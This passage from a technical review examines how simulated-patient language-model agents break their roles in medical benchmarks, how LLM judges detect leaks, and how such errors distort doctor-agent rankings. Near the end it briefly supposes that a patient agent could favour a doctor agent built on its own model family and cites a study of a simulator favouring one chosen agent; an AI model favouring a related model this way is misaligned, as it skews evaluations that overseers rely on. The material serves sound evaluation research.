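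A weakness of the method is that the simulated students are also agents and may not keep to their roles. If an agent assigned to play a weak student performs too well, the rater's correct high mark will look like an error. The correlations therefore depend on both how well the agents play their roles and how accurately the raters mark.

### Judges that look for role breaches

A judge needs written rules as much as a marking examiner does. *RoleFUZZER* (Ghate, Saxon and colleagues, 2026) tests models in roles such as tutor and job interviewer. Its judge uses a description of each level to score every reply against every rule of the role as full adherence, a partial violation or a clear breach. For a tutor, giving hints is full adherence and giving the complete solution is a clear breach. For the appendicitis patient, answering only the question could be full adherence, adding one related detail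 a partial violation, and reciting the whole history a clear breach.

Explicit lists of protected facts seem to help judges detect leaks. *AgentCIScope* (2026), which tests whether office agents reveal private information, specifies in advance what each agent must not disclose. Its judge agreed with people on 95.5% of 157 protected facts (kappa 0.887) and on whether there was any leak in 92.0% of 50 whole tasks (kappa 0.83). In *CI-Work* (2026), a similar benchmark, the judge matched the majority of three annotators in 88.0% of cases. It rarely raised false alarms but missed some subtle leaks, so the reported leak rates are probably too low.

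Subtle changes to medical concepts are hard for both automated judges and people to assess. *A Patient Simulation Framework for Risk Assessment of Conversational Healthcare AI* (2026) reports that its judge had an F1 score of 0.93 against human annotators on medical concepts in general, but 0.77 on concepts that had been altered. The annotators also disagreed with each other on the altered concepts.

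A judge may also notice a breach but have no suitable category for recording it. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an AI system that takes food and drink orders. Its judge could score only intent, brand voice and personalization. In 220 conversations, it wrote 114 notes about faults in the shopping cart or in confirming the order, and marked 113 of them under brand voice. None of these conversations failed the system's automatic check, because the check covered only crashes and a few fixed rules and did not use the judge's scores. The check had also failed none of the 100 conversations in an earlier batch, in which human reviewers confirmed 23 separate defects.

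A medical judge that scored only accuracy, empathy and fluency would have the same problem with oversharing, which is accurate and may well be fluent and warm. Zhang and colleagues also found that faults spread over several turns were the most likely to go undetected. Suppose the appendicitis patient denies any allergies in her third reply and mentions a penicillin allergy in her tenth. Each reply looks fine alone, so the judge must compare them. A judge can usually spot oversharing from one question and its answer.

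Judges can miss the same errors as the agents they assess. *SycoEval-EM*, whose patient model also serves as an evaluator, reduces this risk by adding evaluators from other companies and checking their judgments against those of clinicians.

### What a small number of leaks can show

Even a perfect judge leaves uncertainty when breaches are rare. The clinicians who audited ClinDEF found 2 leaks in 200 cases, or 1%. The simplest 95% interval for a percentage would run from −0.4% to 2.4%, and a negative leak rate is impossible. The Wilson interval avoids this:

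**Interval = [p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)**

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of cases and z is 1.96. With p = 0.01 and n = 200, the interval is about 0.3% to 3.6%. Two leaks are therefore compatible with true rates that differ more than tenfold. If the clinicians had found no leaks, a shortcut called the rule of three would give an upper limit of 3/n, or 1.5%.

These calculations assume that cases are independent, but twenty runs of the same case are not, because one badly worded record may cause the same leak every time. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses an LLM judge to compare reviews of scientific papers and handles a similar problem by repeatedly drawing whole papers at random, with all their reviews, and recalculating the result. The equivalent in a medical simulation is to draw whole cases with all their runs.

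The unit of counting also changes how a rate looks. Suppose a patient agent leaks in 1% of its replies and gives 12 replies per consultation. If the leaks are independent, the chance of at least one leak is:

**1 − 0.99¹² = 11.4%**

A paper could report 99% adherence per reply or 89% per consultation for the same agent. One rate can't be reliably calculated from the other when leaks cluster. In 100 consultations with 1,200 replies, 12 leaks might affect 11 or 12 consultations, or they might all occur in two consultations with a very talkative patient. Researchers should therefore count both the replies and the consultations that contain leaks.

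False alarms accumulate in the same way, so a specificity that looks good for single replies can be far too low for whole conversations. A judge that wrongly flags 3% of clean replies would flag at least one reply in 30.6% of clean 12-reply consultations.

### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

If researchers know a judge's sensitivity and specificity, they can estimate the true breach rate from the observed one. The flags consist of real breaches that the judge caught and clean consultations that it flagged by mistake:

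**Observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)**

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) solves this for the true rate, which gives a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

**True rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)**

Suppose a judge with 90% sensitivity and 97% specificity flags 5% of consultations as breaches. The corrected breach rate is (0.05 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.97 − 1), or 0.02 / 0.87, which is about 2.3%. In 1,000 consultations, about 23 would contain real breaches. The judge would flag about 21 of those and about 29 of the 977 clean consultations, so more than half of its 50 flags would be wrong despite the 97% specificity.

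The corrected breach rate depends heavily on the specificity. It would be 3.4% at a specificity of 98%, 1.2% at 96% and zero at 95%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) therefore recommends estimating both error rates from human-labelled examples and including the uncertainty of those estimates in the final interval. If the 97% came from 100 clean transcripts with three false alarms, the true false-alarm rate could be anywhere from about 1.0% to 8.5%. The corrected breach rate could then range from zero to about 4.5%, even before allowing for other sources of error.

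The correction formula gives a negative rate when the observed rate is below the judge's false-alarm rate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* used a judge with 87.1% sensitivity and 96.8% specificity, and set the corrected rate to zero whenever the observed rate fell below the 3.2% false-alarm rate. If a judge has caught 90% of known breaches and flags nothing in a new set of conversations, breaches there are probably rare. If it has never caught a known breach, the same result is uninformative, and Zhang and colleagues point out that the formula cannot recover the true rate.

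The denominator measures how well the judge distinguishes faulty conversations from clean ones. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags both equally often. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable as this number gets small. It also notes that using one set of error rates for several models assumes the judge makes the same mistakes with all of them. Luo and Laban's results give reason to doubt that assumption, because for one pairing the echoing rate from their judge rose after relabelling while the rate from human annotators fell to zero. Researchers who compare two patient agents should measure the judge's errors on transcripts from both.

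### Choosing transcripts and planting breaches

Reading only the transcripts that a judge has flagged reveals its false alarms but none of its misses. A better sample includes flagged and unflagged transcripts, mixed so that readers don't know which are which.

Suppose a judge flags 50 of 1,000 consultations. People read all 50 and confirm 21 breaches. They also read a random 200 of the 950 unflagged consultations and find one breach. Each of those 200 represents 4.75 unflagged consultations, so the estimated total is 21 + 4.75, or about 26 breaches, and the judge's estimated sensitivity is 82%. Pooling the 250 transcripts without weighting would give 22 breaches, or 8.8%, more than three times the estimated rate of 2.6%, because flagged consultations are overrepresented in the sample.

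However, the sensitivity estimate is very weak because it depends on a single missed breach. One breach in 200 is consistent with 1 to 26 misses among all 950 unflagged consultations, so the judge's sensitivity could be anywhere from 44% to 96%. Narrowing that range by random sampling would require people to read thousands of clean conversations.

Researchers can test a judge with less work by planting breaches. They start with transcripts that careful readers have found clean and change one reply in a copy of each. For example, a simulated patient with appendicitis who is asked when her pain began might answer and also volunteer that she is allergic to penicillin. The judge reads the altered and original versions in random order, without being told that any have been changed. Its sensitivity to that breach is the share of altered transcripts it flags, and its specificity is the share of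 originals it doesn't flag. If it flags 90 of 100 altered transcripts, its sensitivity is probably between 83% and 94%.

The breaches should cover every type the judge is supposed to find, because a judge that always notices a named diagnosis may overlook a patient who says "yes" to the doctor's guess. They should also appear early and late in the conversation. To test an examiner that awards marks, researchers can instead delete the doctor agent's allergy question and the patient's answer, and check whether the examiner withdraws the point.

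Planted breaches can be easier to find than natural ones. If the patient mentions penicillin and the doctor agent then asks whether she has allergies, the judge may react to the odd exchange and not to the leak. Researchers can avoid this by ending the transcript at the altered reply or having the agents continue the conversation from there. They can also take the wording from real breaches in earlier runs. Even then, the measured sensitivity applies only to breaches like the planted ones, so people still need to read some ordinary transcripts to find failures that nobody thought to plant.

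## How role failures change benchmark scores

Whether a benchmark score is valid depends on what someone concludes from it. Suppose one doctor agent correctly diagnoses 65% of simulated patients and another correctly diagnoses 62%. Someone might be justified in concluding that the first agent is better at these cases, but not that it would correctly diagnose 65% of real patients.

People who use such scores often conflate three claims: that the agents kept to their roles, that the simulation resembles real consultations, and that the scores predict clinical performance. Researchers can check role adherence by auditing the transcripts. They can check the resemblance only by comparing the simulation with real consultations, and they need results from the same doctor agents with real patients to check whether the scores predict clinical performance.

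Evidence that an agent follows its case record does not show that it behaves like a real patient. The patient agent in *TeleMedBench* almost never contradicts the record, but it could still be far more patient and articulate than most people with stomach pain.

### How leaks raise a score

A doctor agent's consultations divide into those with a leak and those without. If L is the share with a leak, then:

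**Observed accuracy = (1 − L) × accuracy without a leak + L × accuracy with a leak**

Suppose two doctor agents each see 2,000 simulated patients. Doctor A is slightly better at diagnosis, but doctor B receives four times as many leaks. Both are right 95% of the time after a leak.

| | Doctor A | Doctor B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of consultations with a leak (L) | 5% | 20% |
| Correct without a leak | 1,140 of 1,900 (60%) | 928 of 1,600 (58%) |
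| Correct with a leak | 95 of 100 (95%) | 380 of 400 (95%) |
| Observed accuracy | 61.8% | 65.4% |

The leaks reverse the ranking. They add L × (accuracy with a leak − accuracy without one) to each doctor's score, where L is the leak rate. This is 1.75 percentage points for doctor A and 7.4 for doctor B. If doctor A's leak rate stays at 5%, doctor B scores higher once its own rate exceeds about 10%.

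To change a score, a leak must also help the doctor agent with the task being scored. If the appendicitis patient volunteers her penicillin allergy, the doctor agent is no more likely to diagnose appendicitis, so its diagnostic accuracy stays the same. But it is less likely to prescribe penicillin, so a score for safe prescribing would rise.

The formula describes only the consultations that took place, so doctor A might not have scored 60% if the patient had never leaked anything. For example, leaks might be more common in textbook cases, where the patient agent's model recognises the disease. The consultations without leaks would then be harder than average, and 60% would be an underestimate. Discarding the consultations with leaks can therefore introduce a new bias.

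### Why some doctor agents receive more leaks

The leak rate depends on the doctor agent as well as the patient agent. Suppose the patient agent leaks something useful in 1% of its replies, regardless of which doctor agent asks, and the leaks are independent. A doctor agent that asks 5 questions would then get at least one leak in 4.9% of its consultations, and one that asks 22 questions would get at least one in 19.8%. These figures nearly match the rates for doctors A and B, so the number of questions alone could explain the reversal.

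The type of question also matters. Liao and colleagues noticed that vague questions could draw out extra information. A doctor agent that keeps guessing at the diagnosis also gives the patient agent more chances to confirm it.

Leaks can lower some scores. *KlinikeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 333 cases written by clinicians, each with a list of topics that the doctor agent must ask about. The doctor agent gets credit only if it raises the topic itself, so a talkative patient can't earn points for it. But if the appendicitis patient mentions her allergy before the doctor agent asks, a sensible doctor agent might not raise the topic, and would lose the point. The leak could improve the doctor agent's treatment while reducing its score for history-taking.

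### When the patient withholds too much

A patient agent that fails to report a fact when asked biases the doctor agent's score downwards. Suppose this happens in 20% of a careful doctor agent's consultations and lowers accuracy in those consultations from 60% to 30%. The doctor agent's overall accuracy then falls from 60% to 54% (0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 30%).

Withholding the fact doesn't lower the score of a hasty doctor agent that never asks for it. If that agent diagnoses 55% of patients correctly from the opening complaint and a few tests, it now ranks above the careful agent. Withholding therefore lowers scores most for agents that ask good questions.

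Leaks and withheld facts can also cancel out in an average score, which may look about right even though the patient agent told some doctor agents too much and others too little. Researchers therefore need to count both kinds of error, but they should not count it as an error when the patient agent withholds a fact that its persona is meant to hold back.

### Changing the model that plays the patient

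Researchers can test how much a benchmark depends on its patient agent by running the same cases with a different model in that role. The swap may change the doctor agents' scores, and it may also change their ranking.

Fang and colleagues tried four patient models with eight doctor models on 50 of their cases. Scores shifted, but the ranking stayed relatively stable. On the main measure, a doctor agent passed a case only if it made the correct diagnosis, completed every required action and asked about every required topic. Claude Opus 5 had the highest pass rate on all 333 cases, at 29.4%, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 at 28.8%. On 50 cases, that gap is less than a third of one case. The stable ranking therefore means that strong models stay ahead of weak ones, while two models this close could easily change places if researchers reran the test with the same patient model.

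Removing the simulated patient had a much larger effect. Fang and colleagues did this in another experiment by giving the models all the intake information at once. The published differences imply that GPT-5.4 then diagnosed about 67% of cases and DeepSeek-V4-Pro about 64%. In the interactive version, where the models also had access to tests, GPT-5.4 diagnosed 80.2% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 29.4%.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro covered 87.8% of the required topics in its questions, compared with 73.5% for GPT-5.4, so its low score does not show that it is bad at questioning patients. It was much worse at using the software tools, completing all the required tool calls in only 13.8% of cases, against 53.2% for GPT-5.4. Doctor agents also have to record their diagnosis with a tool, so the low score may partly reflect trouble with the software. Readers can therefore draw the wrong conclusion from a score even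 when the patient agent has made no mistakes.

*MedRoundsQA* (2026) kept GPT-4o as the doctor and changed only the patient model. Across 100 cases, diagnostic accuracy stayed within 2 percentage points. The patient agents had to answer from the case notes, deny symptoms that the notes do not mention, and otherwise say "don't know". These strict rules leave little room for differences between patient models. However, a test with 100 cases could miss a real difference of a few points. Because it used only one doctor model, the test also could not show whether changing the patient model would change the rankings of doctor models.

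A larger shift appeared in customer service. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) kept GPT-4o as the service agent on a set of retail tasks and varied the model that played the customer. The agent's success rate differed by nearly 9 percentage points between customers played by Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. This test also had only one agent, so it could show a change in that agent's score but not in how agents rank.

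### The swap in ClinicalMC

Hou and colleagues' benchmark of hospital stays, ClinicalMC, originally used GPT-4o-mini to play both the patient and the results examiner. They also tested Qwen3-Next-80B and DeepSeek-V3.2 in its place, and concluded that scores changed only slightly and rankings stayed largely the same. Many scores did stay close to the originals, but some of the published results contradict that conclusion.

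| Result for the doctor model | Patient and examiner: GPT-4o-mini | Patient and examiner: Qwen3-Next-80B | Patient and examiner: DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo2-7B, share of recorded tests recommended at admission (English) | 72.76% | 33.19% | 20.59% |
| Qwen-turbo, same measure | 42.24% | 29.73% | 28.63% |
| GPT-4o-mini, F1 for final diagnosis (Chinese) | 28.28% | 71.72% | 71.93% |
| MedGemma, same measure | 58.48% | 58.56% | 58.71% |
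| Qwen2.5 72B, rank among 22 models on average score (Chinese) | 13th | 1st | 4th |

Replacing the agents changed both scores and rankings. GPT-4o-mini scored 30 points below MedGemma on final diagnosis with the original agents and 13 points above it with either replacement. On the English data, HuatuoGPT-o1-7B fell from third to fifteenth of 21 models on average score when Qwen3-Next-80B took over the two roles.

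The patient and examiner may not be the cause, however. The results cover all the doctor models, which suggests that they come from the benchmark's static setting. In that setting, the doctor agent receives the correct answers to earlier tasks, and the patient agent has little chance to influence it. Two replacement models also produced almost identical scores for GPT-4o-mini's final diagnoses, so something else may have differed in the original run. The results tables describe the doctor models as "assessed by" the replacements, so the marking may have changed too.

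ClinicalMC's results also show signs of copying errors. In seven rows of the English results with DeepSeek-V3.2, the scores for final diagnosis and treatment planning are identical. In the English results with Qwen3-Next-80B, the scores listed for Qwen3-Next-80B as the doctor closely match DeepSeek-V3.2-Chat's original scores on all 11 measures, so the labels may be wrong. The comparison is therefore weak evidence both that rankings hold when the patient agent changes and that the patient agent caused the changes in scores. A clearer test would replace one agent at a time in the dynamic setting and repeat each run.

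### How simulated patients differ from real ones

Swapping one language model for another cannot reveal a fault that both share. If every patient agent is too cooperative, scores may hardly change when one agent replaces another, yet still be too high.

*The complexities of patient-centred conversational artificial intelligence* (Matos, Buege and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,053 real conversations between patients and a health chatbot. It found that patients varied widely in how they communicated and expressed emotion, whereas developers often test chatbots on simulated patients who are cooperative and articulate.

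*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 customer service tasks, using the same service agent. The simulated users were more alike and more cooperative than the people. They gave more information at the start and objected less often when the conversation went wrong. Many also rated the service agent more favourably than people did.

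A simulated user can give more information at the start than a person would without breaking any rule. A leak audit could therefore find nothing even when the service agent's task was easier than it would be with people.

Vagueness is another difference. *Think Like a Doctor* (2026) made Kyung and colleagues' simulated patient describe symptoms less specifically. The appendicitis patient might say that her stomach "feels off" instead of giving the exact position of the pain. Three physicians compared single replies from the two versions in 41 scenarios. They preferred the vaguer patient in 46.3% of comparisons and the original in 24.4%, and rated the rest as comparable. The physicians said vagueness was a key reason a reply felt authentic, but they agreed with each other barely more than chance (0.06 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). Counting only definite judgments on cases within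 their expertise raised agreement to 0.48.

### Do simulated users predict results with people?

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,298 people in the UK and gave each of them up to two of ten written medical scenarios. Participants had to choose a course of action, from caring for themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions behind their choice. Three randomly assigned groups could each consult one model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A fourth group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet searches.

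Bean and colleagues then repeated the test with GPT-4o playing the participants. They told it in the prompt that it had no medical knowledge and must not invent symptoms. They ran each scenario ten times with each of the three assistants, for 300 conversations in total.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant alone, given the whole scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
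| A simulated participant with an assistant | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| A human participant with an assistant | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

The simulated participants did much better than the human participants. People who used an assistant did no better than the fourth group at choosing a course of action, and did worse at naming a relevant condition.

Some of the difficulty arose before the assistant gave advice. Bean and colleagues examined 30 of the human conversations and found that 16 began with incomplete information. In seven of those, the person added symptoms later. The assistants mentioned a relevant condition in 65.7% to 73.2% of conversations with people, compared with 90.8% to 99.2% of cases when they read the scenario themselves.

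Participants also often left the correct suggestion out of their final answers. The assistants offered an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, about a third of them correct, and the participants had to choose among them. GPT-4o could use its medical training to make that choice, whatever its prompt said. This problem is smaller in benchmarks that score the doctor agent's own diagnosis, because the patient does not have to pick the right answer. Their scores still depend on how completely the patient describes the illness.

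Bean and colleagues also checked whether the simulation could predict which scenarios people would find difficult. For each assistant, they fitted a straight line relating human scores to simulated scores across the ten scenarios. A slope of 1 would mean that when simulated participants scored 10 points higher on one scenario than on another, people did too. For choosing a course of action, the slopes were 0.33 with GPT-4o, 0.31 with Llama 3 and 0.20 with Command R+. For naming a condition, they were −0.01, −0.17 and −0.01, so the simulated scores had no predictive value for that task.

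The low slopes for choosing a course of action are harder to interpret. In 26 of the 30 combinations of assistant and scenario, the simulated participants were right in all ten runs or wrong in all ten. If people scored 30% on a scenario where the simulated score was 0% and 60% on one where it was 100%, the slope would be only 0.3, even though the easier scenario had the higher simulated score. The estimates are also imprecise, with a margin of 0.25 to 0.38 either way.

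The study is strong evidence against treating a simulated score as an estimate of how well people will do. It does not show whether simulated users would rank assistants in the same order as people, because the fitted lines compare scenarios and there were only three assistants. The assistants date from 2024, so the percentages may not apply to current models. The participants were also imagining an illness, and someone in real pain might describe it differently.

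*Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* gives more encouraging evidence about rankings. It compared a doctor agent trained on simulated patients with the same model before that training. For the comparison, psychiatrists played the patients and did not know which version they were talking to. Independent raters gave the trained version a higher overall score in 46 of 60 matched pairs of consultations (76.7%), and it scored higher on all 18 items of a clinical-skills scale.

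The improvement from simulation therefore carried over to conversations with people. But the psychiatrists followed scenarios with disclosure rules, and decided at each turn whether the doctor agent had done enough to be told an important fact. Real patients don't follow such rules. The comparison also involved only two versions of one model.

### When a flawed patient can still rank doctors

Many researchers accept that their simulated patients are imperfect but argue that this does not matter for comparing doctor agents, since they all face the same patient. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* similarly recommends simulators for broad comparisons between models but not for claims about real users. Results from Zhu and colleagues also fit this argument, since richer case text raised their doctor agents' scores but hardly changed the ranking.

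The leak formula shows when the argument works. If two doctor agents have the same leak rate and the same accuracy after a leak, the difference between their observed scores is:

**Observed gap = (1 − L) × gap without leaks**

The better agent stays ahead, but by a smaller margin. If doctors A and B both had a leak rate of 20%, A's lead would shrink from 2 points to 1.6, and researchers would need about 45% more cases to detect it with the same confidence.

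The formula holds only if the patient agent's errors are equally common and equally helpful for every doctor agent. Researchers therefore have to measure the leak rate separately for each doctor agent, even when all of them are tested with the same patient model.

The patient agent must also treat all doctor agents alike. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) tested what happens when a simulated user gives more favourable feedback to one chosen agent. The favouritism changed the agents' scores and ranks, but none of the four sets of tests for simulated users detected it. A patient agent might favour a doctor agent built on the same model, for example by accepting its advice more readily. Researchers can look for this by running every doctor agent with patient models from several companies and checking whether any doctor scores unusually well with a patient from its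 own model family.

The gap between doctor agents must be larger than the variation between repeated runs, as the close scores in KlinikeBench illustrate.

Even a perfectly fair simulation can rank doctor agents only on the skills it tests. A benchmark that scores the doctor agent's written diagnosis does not measure whether the agent explains its advice so that people follow it, which is where many of Bean and colleagues' participants went wrong. To check whether a ranking holds outside the simulation, researchers could have people consult a few of the agents, including some from the top and bottom of the list, and compare the resulting ranking with the simulation's.

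## Methods for keeping agents in role

Designers can try to prevent a role breach before the consultation starts, catch it while the agents are talking, or discard the conversation afterwards. Each method has drawbacks, and most can cause a new kind of error.

### Withholding what a role does not need

The first decision is what to leave out of each agent's input. In *ResidencyRL*, Liévin, Schmidgall and colleagues (2026) trained a doctor agent at Google on simulated online consultations. The doctor agent reasons before it writes, records its diagnosis and treatment plan with software tools, and is scored against a mark scheme. The patient agent, which runs on Gemini 3.5 Flash, sees none of this, only its instructions, the patient's record and the messages.

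Hiding the doctor agent's recorded diagnosis from the patient agent stops the patient agent from confirming a diagnosis that the doctor agent has not mentioned. Suppose the doctor agent records "appendicitis" and then asks whether the pain has moved. A patient agent that could read the entry might adjust its answer to fit. Hiding the entry takes almost no effort, but it doesn't help if the doctor agent names its guess in a message, which the patient agent has to read.

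Liévin and colleagues let the patient agent volunteer its main complaint, its worries and any questions written into the case. It should give its medical history and the details of its medicines only when asked directly. If the doctor asks several questions at once, the patient should answer only the first, in no more than about 50 words.

Some cases also contain one decisive fact that the patient agent may reveal only in answer to a specific question. In one example, a 33-year-old woman's lips have swollen overnight because of lisinopril, a blood pressure drug she started two weeks earlier. The agent may name the drug only if the doctor asks for the name or class of her blood pressure medicine. A general question such as "Any other medical history?" does not count. In the sample consultation, she first says that she takes "a blood pressure pill" and names it when the doctor asks. Because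 the rule specifies the question, it is easy to recognise when the agent reveals the fact too early.

The same consultation shows how the one-question rule can go wrong. The doctor asks whether the patient could be pregnant and whether she has any other long-term illnesses, and she answers only the first question. The doctor then asks about smoking, alcohol and drugs, and she replies, "No, nothing else." That would fit the question she skipped, but it is false as an answer to the new one, because her record mentions one or two drinks at weekends. Doctor agents that ask one question at a time would avoid this, so the rule may favour them.

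### Unlocking facts turn by turn

A model told to hold back a fact still has that fact in its prompt and can use it too early. In the psychiatric simulator that Mohta and colleagues are developing, a separate component tracks the patient's feelings, attitude and trust, and the model that writes the replies does not receive a hidden fact until the conditions for revealing it are met. The software also removes still-hidden facts from the profile before another model call updates the patient's memory of the conversation. Liao and colleagues' State-Aware Patient Simulator similarly gives its reply model only the passage that answers the question.

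Withholding each hidden fact until a condition is met and the simulated patient's trust reaches a threshold prevents early disclosure more reliably than an instruction does, but it takes more work. Someone has to write the condition and threshold for every fact, and the software needs extra model calls to update the patient's state and memory.

The main new error is withholding too much. If the software misclassifies a considerate question as dismissive, the fact stays locked even though the question should have unlocked it. A reply model that lacks a fact may also deny it. For example, if the appendicitis patient's penicillin allergy is locked when the doctor asks about allergies, the model may answer "None", then mention the allergy a few turns later once it is unlocked. Designers could prevent this by giving each locked fact a holding answer, such as "I'd rather not go into that yet."

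Mohta and colleagues also use a learning algorithm, trained on scores for earlier replies, to choose the patient's behaviour at each turn. Each behaviour combines one of seven feelings, four attitudes, eight kinds of reply and three strengths, which gives 672 possibilities. This could give trainee psychiatrists a suitable challenge. In a benchmark, however, the last doctor agent would face a different patient from the first, so researchers would have to stop the learning before comparing agents. The project is still in progress and has no published results.

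Liévin and colleagues use a simpler control for patients who mislead the doctor, for example by playing down an emergency. Each case has a fixed difficulty level. At level 1 the patient drops the deception after one direct question, and at level 3 it keeps it up for several turns. A fixed level adapts less to the doctor's manner but is easier to repeat.

### Checking replies before the doctor agent sees them

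A check on the finished reply can catch invented facts as well as leaks. Liévin and colleagues' patient agent checks its draft against a list of eleven failures, such as showing more knowledge than a patient could have or cooperating too readily. Drafting and checking in the same model call saves time, but a model that misapplies a rule while drafting may misapply it again while checking. The structured replies that reduced echoing also act at this stage, but they help the agent keep its identity and don't check its facts.

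Mansouri, Marvania and colleagues (2026), in *VeriSim*, use a separate verifier. Their simulated patients have communication problems such as poor memory, limited medical vocabulary, anxiety or shame about sensitive subjects. Llama 3.1 70B plays the patient and also acts as the verifier, but with different information in each job. Each reply goes through five steps:

1. **Draft.** The patient agent writes a reply from the conversation, a description of its communication problems and its record without the diagnosis.
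2. **Split.** The verifier divides the draft into single medical claims. "My chest feels heavy, and I take my blood pressure pill" contains two. The verifier ignores expressions of fear and hesitation.
3. **Search.** For each claim, a program finds the five closest entries in an index of about 100,000 medical terms. Some entries come from the patient's own record, with synonyms and everyday wordings. Many entries also list properties, such as what a drug treats or which part of the body a symptom affects.
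4. **Judge.** The verifier, which has the full record, passes a claim if it matches the record, shares a property with something in it, or is too vague to check. It treats any other claim as invented. It also looks for contradictions with earlier replies, changes in age, sex or occupation, and denials that the persona does not justify. A patient who is ashamed of drinking may deny it at first, but a patient who merely uses simple words may not.
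5. **Retry.** If the draft fails, the patient agent receives an explanation and tries again, up to twice. If both attempts fail, the software sends a neutral reply such as "I'm not sure, can you ask me something else?"

Mansouri and colleagues compared the full system with two simpler versions.

| Version | Rate of invented facts | Realism (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 24.2% | 4.18 |
| Check by prompt, without the index | 17.8% | 4.11 |
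| Full check | 6.7% | 4.05 |

The full check removed nearly three quarters of the inventions, with a small loss of realism. The result did not depend on Llama, since the rate of inventions was 7.1% when Qwen2.5 72B did both jobs. But the paper describes the rate as a share of replies in one place and appears to count whole conversations in another, so the differences between versions are easier to interpret than the rates.

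A separate test compared the verifier's judgments with two clinicians' labels. The verifier caught 71 of 79 invented claims and wrongly flagged 5 of 121 true ones. The eight it missed each shared a drug class or body part with something in the record. The verifier might therefore miss an invented "lump in my tummy" from the appendicitis patient, whose record already contains abdominal pain.

Each attempt needs one model call for the draft and two for the verifier, so a reply that needs both retries takes nine calls instead of one. The first retry corrected only 23% of flagged claims, the second corrected another 74%, and the neutral reply replaced the remaining 3%. The neutral reply can also be an error, for example when the doctor asked about allergies and the patient should have answered.

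The evidence on leaks is much weaker. The verifier is given the diagnosis so that it can notice if the patient reveals it, but its printed prompt does not tell it to check for this, and the comparison above counts only inventions. The patient agent may also know more about the diagnosis than intended. Its printed prompt forbids it to use the name of the disease and has a slot where the software inserts that name. If the code follows this template, the prompt itself gives the patient agent the diagnosis. Using a program to search finished replies for the name, instead of banning it in the prompt, would avoid this.

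The persona can also conflict with the ban on revealing the diagnosis. In one printed consultation, the patient agent plays a woman with chronic rhinosinusitis (long-lasting inflammation of the nose and sinuses) who has diagnosed herself online. She first says she has a sinus infection and later calls her symptoms "Textbook sinusitis". This is in character, but it gives away most of the answer. The doctor agent diagnosed acute sinusitis, which counted as wrong.

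Oversharing can pass the check. If the appendicitis patient is asked when the pain began and adds that she is allergic to penicillin, both claims match her record. The check might also encourage oversharing. It is prompted to judge whether omitting a recorded symptom fits the persona, and taken literally, that instruction applies to almost every short answer. The explanation that follows a failed draft also lists the patient's real entries of the same kind, so a patient agent that invented a diabetes drug could respond by reciting all the medicines in its record.

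Mansouri and colleagues then tested seven doctor models on 300 cases, first with patients who communicated clearly and then with patients who had two communication problems each. Every model did worse with the second group. Accuracy fell least for Qwen2.5 72B, from 84.5% to 69.2%, and most for Mistral 7B, from 58.0% to 33.5%. Consultations with the second group were also 34% to 55% longer. For Qwen2.5 72B, one communication problem lowered accuracy by 9.7 percentage points and three lowered it by 18.0.

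The check makes these losses easier to interpret, because without it invented symptoms might have caused many of the wrong diagnoses. If 6.7% of conversations contained an invention and each one turned a correct diagnosis into a wrong one, inventions would account for 6.7 points, less than half of the smallest loss. Most of the rest probably comes from how the patients communicated, including what they withheld in character. In one case, a 21-year-old man with HIV was too embarrassed to mention genital sores, and the doctor agent suspected glandular fever.

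### Dividing the patient among several agents

Another approach splits the simulated patient's work among several agents. *A Large Language Model–Powered Multiagent Framework Emulating Standardized Patients* (Qu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses five. One turns a teacher's outline into a detailed personality. Another divides the case report into small facts and finds those relevant to the question. A third assesses the question and chooses how the patient should respond, and a fourth writes the reply. The fifth checks whether the reply repeats the question, shows too much medical knowledge or gives too much information at once.

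The design is meant to prevent invention and oversharing. Qu and colleagues compared it with a single agent running on the same model, Qwen3-32B.

| Measure | Single agent | Five agents |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading replies based on information from outside the case report | 4.72% | 1.28% |
| Clinically correct replies | 97.44% | 96.15% |
| Role-playing score (out of 40) | 38.83 | 39.67 |
| Average length of consultation, in turns | 7.5 | 13 |

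The five agents gave fewer misleading replies, but the small difference in correct replies was not statistically significant. Physicians judged replies from 150 dialogue records, all about dental cases and from four systems, so the gap in misleading replies may come from only a few replies. The five agents' prompts also described the patient's personality in much more depth, which Qu and colleagues acknowledge could explain part of the improvement.

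The doctor agent stopped once it had all the information, so the longer consultations suggest that the five agents released it more slowly. But when DeepSeek-V3 filled the same five roles, consultations lasted only 6.3 turns on average. The choice of model therefore seems to matter at least as much as the division of work.

The five agents processed more text than the single agent and took slightly longer to reply, at about three seconds. Qu and colleagues had switched off the model's reasoning mode; with it on, the delay rose above 18 seconds.

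Dividing the work among agents creates new opportunities for error. If the agent that searches the record misses the penicillin allergy, the agent that writes the reply may deny the allergy. A richer personality can also lead the simulated patient to hint at the diagnosis. When the doctor asked whether the patient's gums bled heavily, the single agent described a little blood that stopped by itself. The five-agent patient added that it was worried and asked whether this could be "some kind of inflammation". In a test of diagnosis, that question points the doctor towards an answer, although it sounds natural and physicians gave this version the highest role-playing score. The five-agent system also handled leading questions badly and tended to overreact to them.

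### Discarding failed conversations

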